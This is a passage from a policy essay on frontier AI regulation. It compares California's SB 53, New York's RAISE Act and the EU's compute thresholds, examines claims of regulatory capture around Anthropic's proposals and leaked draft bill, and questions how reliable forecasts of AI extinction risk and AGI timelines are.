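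Only large developers face SB 53's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A single penalty is therefore at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.001% for one that earns $100 billion. Unlike the GDPR's maximum fines, this limit does not rise with revenue, so the penalties matter least to the largest companies.

New York's law was stricter at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments to bring it closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments introduced the $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum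 penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also imposes a duty that California's law lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of its ownership and contact details and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The law does not specify whether these shares depend on revenue. If ten companies split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.0005% for one with $100 billion in revenue.

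The EU's rules also cover smaller models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, typically takes about 10^23 operations. Providers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers can avoid most of the documentation. A firm that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so most start-ups that build on existing models don't have these duties.

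The EU requires providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. The open-source exemptions don't apply to these models. A provider can ask the Commission to exempt a model that is less capable or dangerous than its size suggests, but the threshold doesn't depend on the company's revenue. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

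Neither American law includes an estimate of the cost of compliance. Suppose a large developer needs ten extra employees at $400,000 a year each. That $4 million would be 0.8% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.004% for one that earns $100 billion. The smaller company is at a disadvantage, but frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, so another $4 million a year is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

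The cost would be higher if dozens of states passed different versions of the law. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state approves one. This would remove some duplication, but developers would still have to meet each state's other requirements.

### Are the thresholds in the right place?

Exempting small firms makes sense only if the dangerous models are above the threshold, and recent progress has made that doubtful. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing to train. That December, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled leading American ones. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million,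 roughly one-eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments, but the bill's threshold also counted only the computing used for training.

 

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Models like this improve when they have more time to work through a problem before answering, and a threshold based on training does not count the computation used during that time.

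Even OpenAI's full-size models may have been below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan noted in July 2025 that outsiders did not know whether o1 or the later o3 had exceeded it. Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but it has to publish reports only for models above the threshold. It could therefore release a more capable model that used less computation without publishing a report. Many leading companies publish such reports voluntarily, but a legislature cannot count on all of them to continue.

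Counting operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. Companies near the threshold will favour whichever answer keeps them below it, and those with large legal departments are best able to argue for their preferred answer.

A fixed compute threshold can cover too many firms as well as too few. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million today and the price halves every two years, they will cost about $6 million in eight years, which many small firms could afford. SB 53 addresses this by giving developers with less revenue lighter duties and requiring a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no comparable revenue test to protect small firms.

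Legislators could lower the threshold to catch cheap but capable models, but they would then regulate more of the small firms they meant to spare. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, but leaves the problem to future legislation. If small developers account for a fifth of the risk, for example, a rule that exempts them can remove at most four-fifths of it.

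### Regulating companies by size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Legislators could track these firms' budgets more easily than the latest training methods, and start-ups would know they were exempt.

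The law could also cover dangers that do not come from any particular model, such as a company failing to protect a secret algorithm from foreign spies or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. Companies could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities they had found, instead of reporting on each new model, which would avoid arguments about whether an updated model is new.

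A company might try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier, and courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one.

Research spending also seems a better test than revenue. A start-up that had raised $5 billion and not yet sold anything would count as a small developer under SB 53, even if it had one of the world's most advanced models. A spending test would cover it once it planned to spend more than $1 billion on research in a year.

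Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would still exempt a company that built dangerous models cheaply, such as one that matched the frontier on $200 million a year. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread widely. In that case they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, but they doubt that strict limits on owning powerful models would work without international cooperation, and they worry that such limits would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal therefore suits someone who expects the largest companies to build transformative AI first, but not someone who mainly fears small groups with cheap models.

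### Transparency and licensing

Whether a rule entrenches large companies depends on what it requires as well as whom it covers. Companies subject to transparency rules can keep working while they write their reports, and the major developers had already adopted safety plans before California required them. Winter and Bullock expect such measures to place only negligible burdens on AI companies. Under their approach, taxpayers would bear most of the cost of preparing for transformative AI by paying for expertise inside government. That spending may be wasteful, but it does not put small firms at a disadvantage.

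Some transparency rules help small firms. The EU requires model providers to tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do, which a start-up would otherwise have to find out for itself. California's SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster that would widen access to computing power, although the work depends on state funding.

Large developers must file a statement in New York, and they obtain permission by submitting information and paying a fee. This resembles a licence, but a true licensing system, like the one for new medicines, would require a company to prove first that its model was safe. That could cost far more than $4 million, and the company would have to pay it before earning anything from the model.

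Exempting small firms is not a good way to keep licensing from entrenching the largest companies. Exempting them from reporting loses the government some information, but exempting them from a licence meant to prevent a catastrophe lets a small firm legally build the model the licence was supposed to stop. The government therefore has to license everyone who could build a dangerous model, and that group will grow as computing gets cheaper.

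Supporters of licensing can reply that computing costs already keep most small firms out of frontier AI development. They may welcome a market with few developers, since inspectors can watch ten companies more closely than a thousand. But those ten companies would face less competition and could charge more. If a licence raised prices by 10% in a market worth $500 billion a year, customers would pay an extra $50 billion a year. Part of that would go to shareholders rather than be lost to society, but the total is still twice the $25 billion that removing 5% of the risk was worth in the earlier example with a $100 trillion loss.

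If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the same reduction in risk is worth $10 trillion, so higher prices are a minor objection. But Ball's fear of an AI company with too much power still applies.

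## Does the argument help AI companies write their own rules?

A company with that much power could also use it to influence the law. Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes the rules or the regulator in its own interest. Unlike entrenchment, it requires the companies to seek influence.

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because governments can do things that companies can't, such as keeping out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market and had not let any new airline start flying the major routes since its creation in 1938.

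Suppose a rule lets five companies charge 100 million customers an extra $5 a year each. Each company gains an average of $100 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbyists. Each customer loses only $5, which is hardly worth the time it takes to find out about the rule, so legislators will hear mostly from the companies.

Companies do even better when their allies have nobler motives. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described such an alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality.

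The alliance between Baptists and bootleggers doesn't prove that Sunday closing was a bad policy, but the two groups would have disagreed about enforcement. A bootlegger wants a ban on legal sales but doesn't want the police to arrest illegal sellers. Likewise, an AI company's views on enforcement may reveal more about its interests than its support for rules does.

### How urgency could help the companies

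Many of the executives who say advanced AI may arrive soon also sell AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may instead expose it to regulatory capture. Policymakers who know they don't understand a technology ask for help from people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the dominant companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move too slowly. If he is right, early rules may depend heavily on whoever has a draft ready. A legislature that expects to have ten years can hire engineers and pay for independent research, but if it expects to have only two, it may start from a company's text because nobody else has written one.

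### The dispute over Anthropic

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

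Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. The month before, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which exempts small developers from its heaviest duties. It would be odd for a company to support that law if it wanted to burden them with paperwork.

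The dispute grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that had set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

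Some supporters of regulation were suspicious too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Amodei's rivals may support a common limit because they all want to spend less on competing, or because they are frightened of their own technology but would lose customers by slowing down alone. Either motive would lead them to make the same request, so we can't tell from their support which one they have.

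### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for a law on frontier AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but wants development to go slowly enough to be safe. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
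2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test each model for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, or training inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much more capable model has to wait before it can help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen give the wait as 60 to 90 days.
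5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Sacks again called this "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that big companies can absorb these fixed costs, particularly if they sell a single family of models, and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

Sacks's point about small models is weak because Amodei's plan is for frontier developers, though it would be a good point if Congress defined "frontier" too broadly. Other provisions in the plan could benefit Anthropic, but Sacks's argument about fixed costs doesn't cover them.

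Stigler would probably have noticed the fifth principle first. If rival companies agreed to release better products more slowly, they might be breaking competition law. A statute could make the same agreement legal and punish anyone who broke it. The companies could then keep selling their current models and spend less on developing new ones. But slowing the leading companies would give smaller firms time to catch up, unless the law slowed them too.

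Which companies benefit from the waiting period also depends on how the rule defines a "much more capable" model. If it means a model far ahead of every existing one, only the leading company has to wait, and its rivals gain ground. If it means a model far ahead of the company's own last one, every company has to wait, and the leader keeps its lead.

Amodei would pair the domestic rules with export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Both measures might keep dangerous capabilities away from authoritarian governments, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheap competitors. In Yandle's terms, Amodei could be both the Baptist and the bootlegger. Congress therefore has reason to examine each provision separately, because a company's interest in one doesn't make the others useless.

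Anthropic has also voluntarily accepted some delays. According to Stanton, it makes each new model wait 14 days before doing research on improving future ones, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for everyone. A company can also drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, which is why Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

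### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is better evidence about Anthropic's interests, and it was much gentler on AI companies than Amodei's essay six weeks later.

| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves, and whom the developer may pay | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
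| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| When | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |

Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the danger had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws, including rules on incident reporting.

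*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but only the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users, but not the harm from leaving the model unblocked. The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the law.

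The word "imminent" fits the early-arrival argument especially poorly. The argument is that governments should act on even a small chance of catastrophe, but an official who thought a model had a 1 in 200 chance of causing one could hardly call it imminent. A company could therefore use the argument to get a law passed, then write the law so that it doesn't cover such risks.

Hashim also liked parts of the draft, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. He thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. This is plausible, and a company that fears arbitrary treatment has a legitimate reason to want a judge involved. But a rule that gives Anthropic this protection also protects reckless companies from officials who act fairly.

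Anthropic's head of federal affairs soon promised to revise the draft's language on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, he had not read it, and his team had gone beyond its task. If so, the episode looks more like an ordinary process than a plot. *Law Proofing the Future* describes this process, in which officials who lack expertise ask a company for help and get a draft that favours it.

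### What AI companies lobby for

The leaked bill matches what experts had feared. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence in the United States. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

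Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory is mainly about companies that want strict rules for their competitors. Some experts also feared that companies would get lawmakers to focus on certain goals and neglect others.

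The interviewees described these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The numbers reflect which channels experts noticed, and the most noticeable channels may not be the most effective. The sample was small and recruited partly through people the researchers knew. The interviews also took place before the American fights over frontier AI laws had properly begun. Since then, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has described the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

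The companies' lobbying record since 2022 mostly supports the interviewees. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, including dropping a planned new regulator and narrowing the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. After the legislature made both changes, Anthropic said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

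Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 and its 2026 draft both accept duties to plan and report, but they also make it harder for the government to act before a disaster. That position is defensible, since officials may misjudge a danger that hasn't happened yet. But someone who thought that waiting for proof meant acting too late would want to make early action easier.

Campaign spending supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants one national law instead of many state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, less than a sixth of Leading the Future's reported total, to Public First Action, a group that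 supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

It is hard to sort people into supporters and opponents of regulation, and Brockman is an example. In November 2026, he and Altman published a memo calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Someone can consistently want a national limit and dislike state laws, but a company might take the same position because it finds state laws inconvenient and expects that the national limit will never be adopted.

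Much of the industry's money has gone towards stopping regulation, which gives defenders of early rules a good answer to the claim that regulation is the industry's own project. But if companies can use their money to weaken or prevent a law, capture remains a problem for anyone who wants strict rules.

Other industries can try to capture AI policy too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but grants that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It predicts pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching. For example, a lawyers' association might ask a safety regulator to ban AI legal advice, and the ban would protect its members' fees whether or not the advice was dangerous.

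### Does a motive discredit a forecast?

Someone who profits from a forecast can still be right. Oil companies profit when people expect a cold winter, but that doesn't make the expectation wrong. So even if the accusation against Anthropic were entirely true, it would not show that advanced AI is far off.

It may show that an executive's warning is poor evidence. Suppose you give early arrival a 10% chance before hearing from any AI company. If executives would be 90% likely to issue a warning whether or not early AI was coming, the warning tells you nothing and you should stay at 10%. If they would be 90% likely to warn when it was coming but only 30% likely otherwise, you should move to 25%:

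(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

How much a company's warnings should change our view depends on whether the company benefits from giving them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Telling investors that a product will soon transform the world may attract money. But *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October 2026, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a serious political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. If the warnings were a lobbying strategy, it was not working well. Delaying a model is more convincing than giving a speech, because a company that only wanted publicity would be less likely to accept the cost of a delay.

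The early-arrival argument also doesn't depend on the executives' predictions, because Ord's forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey both give early dates a modest probability. Neither supports Clark's view, as reported by Hashim, that AI may be able to improve itself without human help as soon as 2027.

However, independent forecasters still depend partly on AI companies for evidence. The strongest recent evidence for early dates concerns how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, and outsiders can check that only with the company's cooperation. A legislature that wants to know whether an early date is plausible therefore has a reason to demand the data, even if it distrusts the companies' conclusions.

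The same scepticism should apply to people who oppose regulation. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that complain of capture to stop a rule they dislike. Wei and colleagues also question whether such complaints are sincere when they come from businesses with a stake in the outcome, and cite the investors at Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Sacks's background in venture capital doesn't make him wrong about fixed costs, just as Amodei's job doesn't make him wrong about the danger.

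### Safeguards

Independent testing protects the public only if testers can report a bad result without losing business. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, said that under Anthropic's draft, auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The draft forbade payments that depended on the result, but an auditor who fails a model may still not get hired again.

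An experiment in India suggests how to fix this. Factories in the state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that a factory had met the legal limit. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013), some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and some of their readings were checked. They became 80% less likely to give a factory a false pass, and the factories polluted less. An AI regulator could copy most of this, though it would have only a handful of companies to assign auditors to, and measuring whether a model is dangerous is much harder than measuring smoke.

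Public comment is another safeguard. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before making it final. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information to test whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical evidence that nobody else can match. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

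This is reassuring about what agencies receive, but it doesn't show whom they listen to. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. A company can also skip the comment process and send a draft bill to a legislator.

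Publicity can help with draft bills as well. Days after Politico published Anthropic's bill, the company promised to revise part of it. Congress could require its members to disclose any bill text they receive from a company with a stake in the law. That would take almost no time, so even someone who expects advanced AI within two years could support it.

Officials also need enough expertise to tell whether a company's technical objection is true. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it was important to have AI expertise "not owned by AI companies". Wei and colleagues recommend building this expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. This is difficult because AI companies can pay far more than the government. An agency could hire people from the companies, but their judgment might be biased if they still own shares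 or hope to go back.

Conflict-of-interest rules can address part of that worry. They can require officials to sell their shares in AI companies and wait a year or two before working for a firm they regulated. Outside advisers can disclose their financial and family ties, as Karnofsky did when he mentioned his marriage to Anthropic's president. Very strict rules would leave the government with nobody who has built a frontier model, so requiring people to disclose their conflicts is often better than excluding them. The rules should cover investors who stand to gain from blocking regulation as well as employees who stand to gain from shaping it.

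### What would show capture?

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a company's support for a law doesn't prove capture. In early December 2026 there was hardly any federal law on frontier AI, so by this standard nobody had captured it. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay without a new law. The companies had only signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which fits the interviewees' fear of weak rules better than Sacks's fear of strict ones.

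The lower maximum penalty in New York's amended RAISE Act is a harder case because it suits large developers. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the developers' lobbying caused the cut and that the higher penalty would have served the public better. The governor might have wanted to match California's law anyway.

Future laws should be easier to judge, because people now have Anthropic's draft to compare them with. If Congress passes a law that lets developers choose their own evaluators, and records show that a company supplied the wording, the case for capture will be strong. It will be stronger if legislators had a version with independent evaluators and dropped it after meeting the company's lobbyists. Evidence for Sacks's version of the capture claim would be large developers fighting to extend expensive duties to small firms whose models pose little danger.

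A regulator's behavior after the law passes may be even more revealing. Suppose it finds serious violations at large companies year after year but never fines any of them, while its senior staff keep leaving to join those companies. A small budget could explain the lack of fines, and low pay could explain the departures, but the two together would be hard to explain without capture.

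## Can a low probability of early AI be estimated well enough for policy?

Even a regulator that no company has captured must decide how seriously to take the danger from early AI. The third objection to the early-arrival argument is that nobody knows how likely that danger is. The same 5% figure can be calculated from thousands of past cases or guessed, and critics think a guess can't justify a costly law.

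### The case against extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that if two computer scientists gave an alien landing an 80% chance, people would ask for evidence before preparing for it. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement.

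Past cases are most useful for forecasting when they closely resemble the event, as they do in car insurance. A Greek exit from the euro was harder to forecast because no country had left before, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. People have compared human extinction caused by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

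A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives a precise two-thirds chance of catching a burglar because he has worked out what the burglar wants and where that thing might be. Nobody has a theory like this for AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. They have to guess how much the brain uses, and even the right figure would not show whether people could control the AI.

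That leaves judgement, and people's estimates of the probability of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster's track record can show whose estimate is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government, unlike a private forecaster, has a duty to explain its estimate. If it restricts open models, it takes something valuable from the firms that rely on them and owes those firms an explanation that reasonable people could accept. An unexplained probability doesn't meet that standard. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve "techno-optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower.

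"Does a Small Chance of Early Advanced AI Justify Too Much Regulation?" suggests that most estimates of this chance are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can be a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. The paper deliberately leaves out reasons why estimates might be too low, because it places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI.

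This burden of proof is reasonable for a law that takes away people's freedom, but it doesn't make the critics' own forecasts more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As one reader replied, someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk has little basis for saying which policies would raise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to forecasts of extinction but accept forecasts of AI milestones such as test scores and economic effects. They count a forecaster's success in predicting earlier milestones as evidence about that forecaster's predictions of the next ones. They complain, however, that forecasters often choose milestones that matter little. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with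 the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They wrote that if they had expected real parity that soon, they would have supported making the transition to AGI a global priority.

The first premise of the early-arrival argument concerns a milestone, so much of their essay does not apply to it, but the essay applies fully to the later claim that AI would be catastrophic once it arrived.

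### The 2022 tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the most careful exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

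The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and it could never reward a correct forecast of extinction, so for questions about dates after 2030 it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The idea is that if everyone works hard to find the truth, the truth is also the best prediction of the others' answers. But when there is little evidence, participants may score better by giving a number that everyone has already heard.

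The tournament counted AI as causing extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The estimates for 2100 were as follows:

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that this would be puzzling if participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when events might soon prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed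 about AI risk and found that much of the disagreement came from differences in their general view of the world (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*).

The two groups also differed before they started. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Not everyone took the work seriously. One participant recalled people who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

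Part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters came from disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. When participants instead assumed AI that raised world economic growth above 15% in a year, the experts' estimate was three times as high. Only about 20 experts answered, so these ratios are rough, but they suggest that the groups would still have disagreed about extinction if they had agreed about arrival.

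Superforecasters and experts also disagreed about whether AGI would exist by 2030. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Under the question's terms, the philosopher Nick Bostrom decides whether AGI has arrived, which is an odd method but will produce an answer in 2030.

### How the wording changes the answer

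The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their answers are a better reason to distrust extinction forecasts than the gap between the experts and superforecasters. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 from any cause, and a 2% chance that AI would cause its extinction.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of events with known odds, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction from AI, it fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than before.

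In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the fall to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 100, while odds remind them of lotteries. The follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, so nobody can tell which had more effect. At least one of the answers was wildly wrong, but the follow-up does not show which.

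An institute employee expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters should be better at reasoning about probabilities than the public. That is plausible, but the follow-up did not test either group. The tournament's background material may also have influenced them. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four were 5%.

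Trying to be modest can also produce a bad estimate. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. Some people may arrive at a 1% or 5% chance of early advanced AI in the same way.

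Forecasts of arrival dates also depend on wording, though much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes how surveys of AI researchers test this. A random half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate how likely the milestone is within certain numbers of years. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers who estimated years gave timelines 57% shorter than those who estimated probabilities. A milestone 40 years away for the probability group would be about 17 years away for the other.

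The description of the milestone can matter even more. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would fully automate human labour. These milestones are nearly the same, but researchers gave a 50% chance of the first within 45 years and of the second within 122 years. Their estimates of early arrival also differed, with a 10% chance of the first within nine years and of the second within 20 years.

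A legislator should therefore not rely on the exact year in any survey. But a factor of two or three is small compared with 600,000. The comparison is imperfect because one experiment surveyed members of the public and the others surveyed AI researchers. Still, nothing in the arrival surveys suggests that better wording would lower the estimated chance of early AI from 10% to 1 in a million.

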